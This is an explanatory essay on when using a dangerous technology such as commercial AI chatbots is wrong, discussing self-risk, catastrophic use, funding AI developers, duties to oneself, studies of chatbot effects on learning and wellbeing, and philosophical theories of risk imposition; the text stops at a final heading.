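# When using a dangerous technology is wrong: risk to oneself, catastrophic uses and contributions to danger, applied to commercial AI

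## Three ways in which using a technology could be wrong

The ethics of using dangerous technology is a branch of applied ethics that concerns when it is wrong to use a technology that can cause severe harm, or that someone is developing into one that can. It draws on the ethics of risk, which deals with acts that may or may not hurt anyone, and on consumer ethics, which deals with what buyers owe to the people their purchases affect. The same question has come up about nuclear reactors, laboratory work on dangerous pathogens and ordinary cars. Commercial AI is an unusual case because some people who use chatbots believe that the companies that make them are building something that could end humanity.

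Adam Zerner was in roughly that position when he posted *How should one feel morally about using chatbots* on 11 May 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in the dangers of AI. The effect of his own use seemed negligible to him, since at most it raised demand for chatbots a little and advanced AI capabilities by a tiny amount. He still felt a strong disdain for them, which he compared to refusing to eat at a murderer's restaurant, and he wanted to know whether that feeling was right.

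One of the answers, by Brendan Long, gives two conditions under which using a technology would be bad. The first, which we can call the catastrophe condition, is that using it is itself an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or something comparably final. His example was a chatbot that might kill all humans if someone asked it the wrong question. The second, the resources condition, is that using it increases the resources that go into making it powerful enough for such a risk to exist.

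Long judged that ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI sells, met neither condition. On the catastrophe condition, he said only that he did not think it currently held and that he believed "Eliezer" would agree (presumably Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for predicting that advanced AI will kill everyone). He thought the resources condition was not met because the big AI companies are not short of funds, so his $20 a month would not change what they can build.

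He then listed circumstances in which he might feel differently. His use might lead other people to use ChatGPT more, though he doubted it could do so by much because the hype was already so high. He might belong to a coalition large enough for OpenAI to notice its boycott. Or he might use ChatGPT so much that his payments became significant to the company, in which case he would consider switching to open-source models. In each case his choice would affect how much OpenAI has to spend, so the resources condition might hold. The writer Rutger Bregman has since called for a boycott. *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his appeal, which likened the moment to the Montgomery bus boycott and its single target, one bus company in one city.

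### How the two conditions are related

The resources condition depends on the catastrophe condition. On Long's account, helping a company build a better chatbot is objectionable because a sufficiently powerful successor might be able to kill everyone, not because such help is wrong in itself. Someone confident that AI will never gain that ability can set both conditions aside.

The catastrophe and resources conditions differ in what has to happen between the act and the harm. Under the catastrophe condition, disaster follows almost directly from the user typing the question. Under the resources condition, the user's payment leads to disaster only if the company spends some of it on more capable systems, its researchers succeed, somebody deploys or misuses the result, and whatever safeguards exist by then fail. Other people make those choices later and could choose otherwise, which lowers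 the probability that a given payment ends in disaster. Separately, their involvement may change how much of the blame belongs to the person who paid.

Read literally, Long's resources condition covers only resources that lead to a technology that is catastrophic *to use*. But a company could also build a system that does its damage before any customer uses it, during testing or after a thief has copied it. The same objection would apply to money that helped pay for that system, and it seems reasonable to read the condition as covering that money too.

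Neither of Long's conditions covers the user's own safety. Suppose a device sometimes kills its operator but never harms anyone else, and its maker plans nothing worse. The device meets both conditions. Using it might still be wrong, or it might merely be foolish, and the conditions don't help decide which. Risk to the user therefore has to be a separate ground.

### Terms

*Use* here means operating a technology for one's own purposes, whether or not one pays for it. Building or selling the technology is a different activity with different duties. A *dangerous technology* is one that can cause severe harm now, or that someone is developing into one that can. A person could therefore think today's AI chatbots are harmless and still count them as dangerous technology because of what their makers intend to build next.

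Long's word was "bad", which can mean at least two things. It can mean that there is a *pro tanto reason* against an act, which is a reason that others can outweigh. Breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch is bad in this sense, even when one does it to drive a neighbour to hospital. "Bad" can also mean that an act is *impermissible*, which is to say wrong, and not just unwise or regrettable, once one has counted all the reasons for and against it. If asking a chatbot the wrong question really had a substantial chance of killing everyone, asking it would be impermissible, since hardly anything could outweigh that risk. Adding a few dollars to a company's research budget is more plausibly bad in the pro tanto sense. Much of the disagreement about AI subscriptions is about how strong that reason is and what reasons there are to subscribe.

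*Expected harm* is the size of a harm multiplied by the probability that the act causes it. An experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all two million inhabitants of a city has an expected harm of 2,000,000 × 0.000001 = 2 deaths. The probability used is the amount by which the act raises the chance of the harm. If the city already faces a ten per cent chance of destruction, and a purchase raises that chance by one in a billion, the expected harm of the purchase is 0.002 deaths.

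Some people reject this way of reckoning. In *Against Vibes Part 2* (2026), Bowman, of the University of British Columbia, denies that good and bad are quantities. Bowman holds that harm always outweighs pleasure, and that an action that causes even a small harm is unethical if a harmless alternative was available and the consequences were reasonably foreseeable. This rule is clear for harms that are certain but gives much less guidance about a one-in-a-million chance. Bowman more or less concedes this, advising people to try their best as matters become more complex and less certain. Because most of the questions about AI involve small probabilities, expected harm is hard to do without, even for someone who doubts that it settles what is right and wrong.

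### Three cases without AI

A woman with no dependants rides a motorcycle alone on a closed track, knowing how often riders crash. If she crashes, only she gets hurt. This is *self-risk*, a risk of harm that falls on the user alone. The ride may be a bad idea, but it is much less obvious that she wrongs anybody.

A *catastrophic use* of a technology is one that could by itself cause harm on the scale of a society or of humanity. An example is a physicist starting an experiment that has some chance of destroying the city around her laboratory. Long spoke only of existential risk, but the wider definition includes disasters short of extinction, since it would be odd to object to an experiment that might kill everyone and have no view about one that might kill a million. The physicist may also be risking her own life, but that has little to do with why the experiment is wrong. The city's residents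 would have the same complaint if she ran it by remote control from another continent.

A man buys a perfectly safe kettle from a firm that spends its profits on developing a weapon that could destroy cities. His purchase is a *contribution to danger*, a use that gives others money, data, demand or reputation that helps them build dangerous capabilities. The objection is to paying the firm, not to using the kettle. It would disappear if the firm closed its weapons programme or if he had inherited the kettle.

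Using a technology can be wrong on several of these grounds at once, and each depends on different facts. Better information and a free choice largely answer a worry about self-risk, but they don't answer the objection that the physicist endangers her neighbours, whom she never asked. A lower probability of an explosion makes the neighbours safer but is irrelevant to the kettle. An argument that answers one objection may therefore not answer the others, so Long needed separate reasons for saying that ChatGPT met neither of his conditions.

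The harm from many separate uses can add up to something enormous without any of them being a catastrophic use. Cigarettes kill millions of people a year, yet no single cigarette could devastate a society, and most of the risk from each one falls on the smoker. AI also differs from an inherited kettle in that a user who pays nothing may still contribute to the danger. A chatbot and the dangerous system that might succeed it come from the same line of research, and people's conversations with today's model can be used to train the next one.

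### What the list leaves out

A motorcycle ridden on a public road endangers pedestrians. That risk does not fall on the rider alone, is far from catastrophic, and has nothing to do with funding research. So the three grounds leave out ordinary harm to other people, which is what most public criticism of AI is about.

Bowman's rule about harm is strict, but he concluded that none of the usual complaints about generative models creates a general duty not to use them. These complaints are that the models use too much electricity and water, infringe copyright, produce poor work and put people out of jobs. He argued that using electricity does no harm in itself, and that one person's use has no effect on whether companies build new data centres. He doubted that copyright infringement harms anybody much, and he thought current intellectual property law does significant harm of its own. If somebody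 submits a thoughtless research paper written with a model, he held that person responsible for wasting the reviewers' time, rather than the model. He attributed layoffs to employers, and thought one person's use probably doesn't cause anybody to lose a job.

The reply about thoughtless papers seems right, and it means that the verdict depends on what a person does with the output. The reply about electricity is weaker than it looks. Willison (2026), who blogs about AI tools, noted that earlier estimates of energy and water use generally covered single prompts to a consumer chatbot, and passed on Simon P. Couch's observation that coding agents use far more. Knowing that a few chat questions use a negligible amount is therefore not much help in judging an agent that works all afternoon. Bowman also objected that the energy argument would lapse if models became more efficient, but that is not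 a defect in a moral argument. Long's verdict on ChatGPT also depends on facts that could change, as he acknowledged by writing that the catastrophe condition did not "currently" hold.

Complaints about labour, by contrast, concern how a technology was made. *Ethical Concerns with Generative AI*, an online educational text, cites Billy Perrigo's 2023 report in *TIME* that OpenAI used Kenyan workers paid less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic. Any wrong in that arrangement happened before later users opened ChatGPT, so their choices can neither cause nor prevent it. The same is true when a company has already copied an author's books. If such past wrongs make using ChatGPT wrong, the reason must be something other than harm caused by that use.

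The one complaint Bowman accepts closely resembles the resources condition. He thinks that the AI industry is accumulating power over workers and the public, that it uses this power to do harm, and that any action which adds to the power is unethical. Long's view is nearly the same, with human extinction in place of economic domination. The two also agree, for somewhat different financial reasons, that a subscription adds nothing that matters. But Bowman has a broader idea of what counts as a contribution. In his view, people empower the industry when they use its products uncritically, report its claims without checking them, or help spread the products into new settings. Long considers money and the example set to other users but does not discuss data or credibility, which is why the definition of a contribution to danger given above includes them.

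If an AI system had experiences that could go well or badly for it, a person might also wrong the system by how he used it, even if no human were worse off. Whether any present system has such experiences is an open question. The three grounds would not cover such a wrong, since they all concern harm to people.

The list omits the benefits of using the technology. Thomas Kwa, who also answered Zerner, thought that using chatbots and feeling fine about it was a "no-brainer", largely because they raised his productivity by several percentage points. Another respondent, who posted as Alexei and had decided to abstain, found that justification laughable given the long-term consequences. A productivity gain of a few percentage points could not justify a real chance of killing everyone, but it could easily outweigh a contribution whose expected harm is close to zero. Alexei would need to show that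 the contribution is larger than that, or that its size doesn't matter. He thought that individual choice is the only leverage a consumer has.

Long wrote that use would be bad *if* one of his two conditions held, but he did not write "only if". Someone using a technology that meets neither condition avoids two serious objections but may still be harming a pedestrian, a reviewer or himself.

### How people use commercial AI

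The companies that build the most capable AI models of their time, known as *frontier developers*, offer them mainly as chat products and as agents. In a chat product, the user types a question and reads the reply, which affects the world only if the user acts on it. An *AI agent* carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. For example, Claude Code, which the developer Anthropic sells to programmers, can edit files and run commands by itself. This difference matters for catastrophic use because an agent can act before anyone has read what it is about to do.

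Many chat products have a free version with limits on use. A subscription costs a fixed amount, $20 a month in Long's example, so the developer may make or lose money on a subscriber depending on how much they use the product. Businesses and programmers often pay per token instead. A token is a fragment of text about the length of a short word, so their bills rise with the amount of text the model reads and writes. A company that pays per token and runs agents all day can easily become the kind of customer whose payments Long thought might matter.

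An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download. (Long called such models open source, a common but looser term.) A person with a powerful enough computer can run one at home without paying the developer or sending it any conversations. Long was referring to this when he spoke of "free-riding". The user contributes no money or data, though a widely downloaded model still earns its developer a reputation.

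## Risk that falls only on the user

Someone who runs an open-weight model at home sends its developer no money or conversations, but she could still harm herself with it. She might talk to it every evening instead of seeing her friends, or give it so much of her work that she forgets how to do the work herself. Most people would call that unwise, but it is harder to call it wrong because it isn't clear whom she has wronged.

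### The case that self-risk is never enough

The view that she has done nothing wrong owes a lot to John Stuart Mill. In the opening chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he argues that others may compel an adult, by law or by the pressure of public opinion, only to prevent harm to someone else. Philosophers now call this the harm principle. Under it, others may argue or plead with her for her own good, but they may not force her.

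Taken alone, this principle is about what other people may do to her, so she might be acting wrongly even though everyone else has to put up with it. Mill goes further in his fourth chapter, where he says that faults such as rashness or an inability to live within one's means are "not properly immoralities", however far a person takes them. Other people may pity someone with these faults, avoid him or warn their friends about him, but they should not resent him. Mill thought that "duty to oneself" means either prudence or self-respect and self-development, and that nobody is accountable to others for any of these.

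Consent is another reason to think that a user who risks only herself wrongs nobody. A stranger who reads my diary wrongs me unless I invited him to read it. Similarly, a user who knows a technology's risks and accepts them has given the consent that would normally remove a complaint. Aristotle likewise argued that suicide could not be an injustice against oneself, because nobody suffers injustice voluntarily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* objects that people do sometimes choose to suffer injustice, for example by deciding that an elaborate home security system isn't worth the money. But in that case the person is wronged by a burglar, who never had permission. When the risk is entirely the user's own doing, nobody else has wronged her.

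### Could she owe it to herself?

Immanuel Kant thought that people have moral duties to themselves as well as to others. He held that one must always treat humanity, in oneself or in anyone else, as an end and never merely as a means. He used "humanity" to mean the capacity to set and pursue one's own ends. If he was right, the user could wrong herself even when the risk falls only on her.

A duty that concerns oneself is a duty *to* oneself only if one owes it to oneself. Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, gives the example of a health professional who has a duty to get enough rest. The duty concerns her own body, but she plausibly owes it to her patients or her employer. Mill could accept a duty like that, but the claim that the professional might owe it to herself is controversial.

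Marcus Singer argued in 1959 that nobody can owe anything to himself. Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* (2020), sets out the three premises:

1. If one person has a duty to another, the other has a right against him.
2. Anyone who has a right can give it up, which releases the other person from the duty.
3. Nobody can release himself from a duty.

If you owe a friend $5, she can cancel the debt but you can't. If you owed yourself $5, you would be both debtor and creditor, so you could cancel the debt whenever it became inconvenient. Singer concluded that this would not be a debt.

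The most popular reply, which many Kantians favour, is that duties to oneself exist but don't come with rights that anyone could give up. They are standing requirements to respect and care for oneself. Muñoz objects that nobody can demand or enforce these requirements, so they look more like moral advice than duties. This objection matters for the argument about chatbots below, which depends on a Kantian duty of roughly this kind.

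Paul Schofield defends a duty to oneself that is closer to an ordinary debt. On his view, a young smoker owes it to herself not to give herself lung cancer later, because the person she will be at sixty could legitimately complain. She can't release herself from the duty now, since she doesn't yet occupy the point of view from which she would complain. Muñoz replies that this would make it wrong to let a dentist take out one's wisdom teeth. The patient will be groggy and uncomfortable, and on Schofield's account she can't consent to that in advance, even though the operation spares her worse pain afterwards. One could repair the view by letting the later self complain only about choices that leave her worse off overall. That would permit the operation and still make the smoking wrong, but the duty would then be hard to distinguish from prudence.

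Muñoz himself rejects Singer's third premise. He thinks people can release themselves from duties but remain bound until they do. Similarly, a person may not ride a neighbour's bicycle without asking, even if the neighbour would certainly say yes.

But if choosing to harm oneself cancels the duty not to, that duty can never be a reason against the choice. Muñoz accepts this and doesn't think it a problem, because some duties to other people work the same way. If you know that a friend would happily lend you her pen, your duty not to use it without permission is a reason to ask first, but not a reason to leave the pen alone. Schofield doubts that anything so easy to escape is a duty, and compares a person with such a duty to a prisoner who holds the keys to her own handcuffs. Schaab supports this objection with the example of Francis, who destroys his best painting because his brother has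 mocked it, and later blames himself. His self-blame seems appropriate, but it would make no sense if destroying the painting had also released him from any duty to keep it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes an intermediate position to Kanygina, that self-release has to meet the same standards as consent between two people, so a careless or confused decision doesn't count. In Kanygina's example, a woman with diabetes who knows the risks asks herself what harm there could be in a piece of cake or two, and eats it. She later feels guilty, and the guilt seems appropriate. This position seems the most relevant to chatbots, because few people deliberately decide to become dependent on one. But on this view only careless choices are wrong, because someone who thought about the risk and judged it worth taking has released herself.

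Muñoz also suggests that some duties may be too important to waive for trivial reasons. It would be wrong to torture a willing victim for fun, and perhaps equally wrong to do something comparable to oneself. An adult who spends too long talking to a chatbot is doing something far less serious.

### Aylsworth and Castro on letting a chatbot write

In *Should I Use ChatGPT to Write My Papers?*, Aylsworth and Castro (2024) apply the Kantian idea to undergraduates writing humanities papers. By this they mean assignments that ask a student to give or assess reasons for a nontrivial conclusion, such as that eating meat is wrong.

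They don't think the usual objections explain why a student should write such a paper herself. Cheating is wrong, but what counts as cheating depends on the instructor's rules. They think students would still have a reason not to use chatbots for such papers even if every instructor at their university allowed it.

Aylsworth and Castro object to the argument from lost skills because people lose skills all the time without any great harm. Hardly anyone can change a typewriter ribbon now. London cab drivers spend years memorising 25,000 streets, and other drivers manage with GPS. To show that losing the ability to write unaided would be bad, one has to say what is valuable about it and why that value exceeds what the chatbot provides. It isn't enough that employers expect this ability, because they may stop caring about it. Aylsworth and Castro have more sympathy for the slogan that writing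 is thinking, but they point out that plenty of difficult mental activity, such as counting the blades of grass in one's garden, has no objective point.

Their own argument goes as follows:

1. You have a duty to cultivate your humanity, because this capacity is valuable for its own sake.
2. If you have a duty to cultivate something and come across a good and unique opportunity to do so, you ought to take it unless you have a good reason not to.
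3. Writing your own humanities papers is such an opportunity.
4. So you ought to write your own humanities papers.

In support of premise 1, they say that anyone who argues that this capacity is worthless must use it to give her reasons, and so endorses it. But using a capacity isn't the same as valuing it for its own sake. A case they take from James Griffin supports the premise better. If a benevolent despot could make you happier by making all your decisions for you, you would probably still refuse.

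Premise 2 rests on an example from David Velleman, about a man who swims twice a week to stay fit and one morning doesn't feel like it. He is awake, the pool is open and he has nothing better to do. If he treats not feeling like it as reason enough to stay in bed, he was never really committed to swimming. The duty to cultivate one's humanity leaves only limited choice about how and when to fulfil it. A death in the family is a good reason to put off a paper, but finding the paper tedious isn't.

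Premise 3 is based on the circumstances of university students. They have just become old enough to run their own lives, they have more time for this sort of thinking than they are likely to have again, and an expert will read what they write. Aylsworth and Castro limit the claim to well-designed assignments that receive real comments from the instructor. They also grant that oral exams or discussions might serve the same purpose.

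A student usually writes many papers, and letting ChatGPT write one out of ten hardly shows that she has given up on thinking for herself. Aylsworth and Castro call a failure of this kind "morally impermissible", but their argument seems to support only a pro tanto reason against each delegation, which becomes serious when delegation is a habit.

Aylsworth and Castro (2026) report and answer three other objections from Martin Sticker in *Using AI, Using Humanity*. He thinks that they use "humanity" ambiguously, that their argument would require every student to specialise in the humanities, and that the better Kantian objection to language models is about using *other* people as mere means. The latitude in the duty at least partly answers the objection about specialising, since a physics student can cultivate her judgement elsewhere. But if Sticker is right about using other people, the problem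 is no longer one of risk to oneself.

### Does the argument apply outside education?

Aylsworth and Castro say that most uses of a chatbot are not wrong. They see nothing wrong, for example, with giving a chatbot one's boarding passes and hotel receipts and letting it draft a travel report for the university. They also distinguish experts from learners. Top chess players improve by studying with computers, but only because they first learned to play without them.

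On this view, whether it is wrong to hand over a task depends on the task, and a few adult cases resemble the student's. A man who asks a chatbot whether to leave his wife, then does what it recommends without considering whether he agrees, comes close to hiring Griffin's despot. If he had asked for considerations he might have missed and then made up his own mind, the chatbot would have helped him exercise the capacity that the duty protects. A programmer who has a chatbot write routine code, or a doctor who has it write a letter to an insurer, loses nothing that Aylsworth and Castro think morally important, though either may lose a skill that somebody else depends on.

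So the argument gives adults a reason not to let a machine choose their ends. It doesn't give them a reason to avoid chatbots.

### What chatbots do to their users

How much this matters in practice depends on how large the risks are. The evidence is better for risks to learning than for risks to mental health.

Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025) studied loneliness among chatbot users in a four-week randomised trial with 981 people, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. They assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. These assignments made only small differences. Personal conversations, for example, slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence. More worryingly, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more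 dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so this result is a correlation, and lonely people may simply have more free time to spend on it. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, we can't tell from it whether abstaining would have been better.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found a benefit over shorter periods. Talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The two results are compatible, since a companion could comfort someone for an evening and still be bad for them over a year, but neither study lasted long enough to settle whether this happens.

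Trials of learning point more clearly to harm. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students to practise mathematics with or without AI. Students with an ordinary chatbot interface to GPT-4 did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without it. Other students used a version that gave them hints, written with teachers' help, instead of answers. They did 127 per cent better in practice than students without AI, and the harm on the exam largely disappeared.

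Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found something similar among adults. They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz immediately afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. The AI group was not significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score better than those who just took its code, but they chose their own approach, so that comparison is again a correlation. The trial was small and didn't measure what people remembered a month later. It tested how people learn something new, so it doesn't show that experienced programmers lose what they already know.

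These results fit the distinction between experts and learners fairly well. They also suggest that much of the harm depends on how a person uses the tool, so an informed adult can avoid it more easily.

The figures on severe mental distress come from OpenAI itself. *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations*, published in October 2025, estimated that in a given week 0.07 per cent of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent have conversations that contain explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI was then reporting about 800 million weekly users, so these shares come to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, with some overlap.

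Many users are in trouble, but these figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many in crisis, and OpenAI published no comparison with similar people who don't use chatbots. Its detection methods may also miss cases or count people who are fine. The figures do show that a developer can't treat vulnerable users as a rare exception, but they are very weak evidence of danger to an adult in ordinary health.

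### When the risk stops being the user's own

Mill's defence of self-risk covers only adults in possession of their faculties. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, he discusses a man about to cross a bridge that is known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge only might give way, the bystander should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated to think. A person in a suicidal crisis is in much the same position as a man too agitated to think.

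A user whose consent fails in this way has not necessarily done wrong. A thirteen-year-old who becomes attached to a chatbot has not wronged anybody. The fault, if there is one, lies with adults who could have protected her, including those who designed and sold the product. Nor does a customer do wrong when a company conceals a risk it knows about. She accepted only the risks she had heard of, and she is the one entitled to complain.

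The judgment changes when somebody else depends on the user. Mill held that a man whose extravagance leaves him unable to support his children deserves condemnation for failing his family, not for the extravagance. He thought a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty, though nobody should be punished simply for being drunk. By the same reasoning, a father who neglects his children because he spends his evenings with a chatbot wrongs them. Mill required definite damage, or a definite risk of it, to a person or the public, so a vague worry that society will have fewer good writers is not enough.

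Loss of professional skill is probably the most important case of this kind. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk, Kitala and colleagues (2025) studied examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could account for some of the drop, and the tool was an image-recognition system, not a chatbot. If the decline is real, though, it harms patients, who did not choose the risk. A doctor who notices her skill slipping owes it to them to practise without AI or to make sure she never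 has to work without it.

If nobody else depends on the skill a competent adult might lose by using commercial AI, the risk to herself gives her good reasons for caution and, if the Kantians are right, a moral reason to make certain decisions herself. That risk is very unlikely to make her use of commercial AI impermissible. It also gives her no reason to choose one company over another because of what each is building, or to cancel a subscription and run an equally absorbing model at home.

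## When a small chance of catastrophe makes an act wrong

A user who harms only herself has usually wronged nobody. Risk to other people is more serious, but imposing it can't always be wrong, because nearly every act carries some. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, gives the example of a man who puts bread in his toaster. The toaster might start a fire that kills his neighbour, with a probability of around one in billions. A ban on imposing any risk would forbid making toast, driving, and most of what people do near one another. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, calls this the paralysis problem.

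The obvious alternative is to compare expected benefits with expected harms. This test permits making toast, but also risking everyone's life if the expected benefits are large enough.

Before the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion could start a chain reaction that burned up the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had turned out greater than three in a million, and that it came out slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive then, so his limit amounts to 2,300,000,000 × 0.000003 = 6,900 expected deaths.

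In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) finds it hard to see how anybody could have calculated such a figure. The physicists argued in their written analysis that, given established physics, a runaway reaction was unreasonable to expect, and they gave no probability. Hans Bethe, a leading theorist at Los Alamos, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large. But as far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected Buck's account, so Compton presumably did see a risk of that size as the most he could accept. If the chance really had been just under three in a million, would it have been wrong to go ahead?

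### Adding up expected deaths

If only expected deaths matter, going ahead could easily have been right. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, and a weapon that shortened it by even a few weeks might have saved many more than 6,900 lives.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk gives some reasons to distrust calculations of expected harm. Suppose someone must choose between a one in 1,000 chance that one person dies and a one in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected harm is 0.001 deaths for the first option and 0.0005 for the second, so minimizing it requires her to accept the risk to the fifty, even if she thinks it especially important to avoid large disasters. The calculation can also favour an unfair distribution of risk. It ranks giving one person a 90 per cent chance of death above giving each of a hundred people a 1 per cent chance, because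 0.9 expected deaths is less than 1. Some decision theorists weight outcomes differently according to how bad they are, but then somebody has to choose the weights.

The sum also leaves out whose risk it is. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, points out that maximising expected utility makes no moral distinction between exposing oneself to a danger for some advantage and exposing somebody else to it. Compton adds the same three millionths of a death to the total as a farmer in Peru, even though only Compton had chosen to work on the bomb.

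### Rights against risk

A right not to be put at risk would explain why the farmer has a complaint. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how likely an act must be to violate someone's rights before the risk itself counts as a violation. The standard example used to show that some risks do count comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson's "Imposing Risks". A man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger, the chamber happens to be empty, and the stranger never finds out. The stranger is unharmed, but it is natural to say that the shooter violated his rights, and a bystander could justifiably have used force to stop him.

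If roulette infringes a right and making toast doesn't, perhaps people have a right only against risks above some threshold. Nozick doubted that any threshold would be credible, because stealing even a penny violates a right. Smith describes two further problems. Suppose the threshold is one in 500,000, and the shooter picks at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet. The sleeper's chance of death is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but the shooter still shouldn't pull the trigger.

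A threshold also lets people avoid infringing anyone's right by spreading a risk across more people. If a man tips a toxic chemical into a pond he shares with his neighbour, the neighbour faces a one in 1,000 chance of harm. If he tips it into a river instead, each of a million people downstream faces a one in a million chance, which is too low to infringe anyone's right. Yet the chance that at least one of them is harmed is almost two in three.

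The philosopher David McCarthy accepts that every risk infringes a right, but says that good enough reasons can justify the infringement. His view handles the river case, since a million infringements are worse than one. But wanting toast is a weak reason, and a right must be weak if that is enough to justify infringing it.

Smith proposes measuring risk by how abnormal the harm would be, instead of how improbable. If the sleeper dies, nobody needs a special explanation, because the bullet had to be somewhere. If making toast kills a neighbour, people will ask about faulty wiring or why nobody raised the alarm. Smith holds that we have a right against harms that would be a fairly normal result of someone's action, even when they are very unlikely.

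Smith's proposal fits roulette well but the bomb test badly. If the atmosphere had ignited, that would presumably have been because established physics was wrong somewhere, which would be extremely abnormal. So on this proposal the test would have infringed nobody's rights, even with the whole world at stake. Smith notes that one could also accept a right against high probabilities of harm, but then a threshold is needed again. A risk at Compton's limit would infringe everyone's right if the threshold were one in 500,000, but not if it were one in 300,000.

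### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualists look for a justification that works for every individual. On T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is right if it is permitted by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and people may reject a principle only for personal reasons. Small complaints therefore never add up to outweigh a large one, so we should save one woman from a fatal illness rather than spare any number of people a headache.

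Contractualists disagree about whether to judge complaints against a risky act before or after its outcome is known. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) illustrates the dispute with a case from *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015). A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. A safe vaccine saves all of them but paralyses one of each child's legs. A risky vaccine has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing each child and otherwise leaves them unharmed.

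The risky vaccine is worse if we judge complaints afterwards (*ex post*), because some child will almost certainly die and have a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg. But it is better for every child if we judge beforehand (*ex ante*). If a healthy life is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the safe vaccine is worth 8 to each child and the risky one 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Frick would choose the risky vaccine, since we could then tell every child that we did what was in their best interest. Scanlon originally judged complaints afterwards but has since changed his position, crediting an early version of Frick's article.

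Rüger objects that judging beforehand makes too much depend on ignorance. Suppose a villain has 26 hostages in glass boxes and asks you to choose whether he kills the one in the weakest box or injures the other 25, leaving each with a life worth 9.5. If you can see who is in the weakest box, you should save her, because her complaint is by far the strongest. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's prospects are worth about 9.62 if the villain kills one and 9.52 if he injures the rest, so on Frick's view you should let him kill. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should change which choice is right.

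Extinction raises another difficulty because everyone lives or dies together. The bomb test gives each person a three in a million chance of dying. Before the test, each person therefore has only a weak complaint, and it gets no stronger when 2.3 billion others share it. A modest benefit to each person would then justify the test. Judging afterwards doesn't help much. The risky vaccine is almost certain to kill somebody, but the test will probably kill nobody. If we count a merely possible death at full strength, we again have to forbid toast, and if we discount it because it is unlikely, we return to Frick's view. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live under. But as long as we compare only individual complaints, a risk to everyone looks no worse than the same risk to one person.

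### Fair exchange and precaution

Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, which other considerations can override, and tries to say when they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks we may expose a person to a risk if her society distributes risks and benefits fairly and she gains from the arrangement. For example, one neighbour may drive past another's house because the other may drive past his, and both are better off because they can drive.

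This explains the Peruvian farmer's complaint better than the other theories do. He had no comparable risk to impose on Compton in return, and perhaps not much to gain. But reciprocity can't be enough by itself. If every country could run one doomsday experiment a year, the arrangement would be equal but still reckless. Hansson can reject it because it isn't to anyone's advantage, but we would still have to estimate probabilities and benefits to show that.

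Precautionary rules are for cases in which nobody can estimate the probabilities well. The legal precautionary principle, which appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration and in European Union law, is fairly mild. When there are reasonable scientific grounds to suspect a danger to health or the environment, we may act against it, and often should, before the evidence is conclusive. A stronger rule, prohibiting any act that might cause a catastrophe, can forbid every option, because the alternatives might cause one too. Research on a dangerous virus could start a pandemic, but abandoning the research could leave the world without a vaccine when the virus evolves on its own.

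Comparing the options seems more useful. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, take a test from the Nuremberg Code, a founding statement of research ethics. An experiment that endangers human life is acceptable only if its humanitarian benefits sufficiently offset the risk and there is no safer way to get them. If a safer line of research would produce the same vaccine, the dangerous experiment is wrong even when it would save more lives than it is expected to take. The second condition never forbids every option, since the least dangerous way to get the benefit always meets it.

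### When nobody would be left

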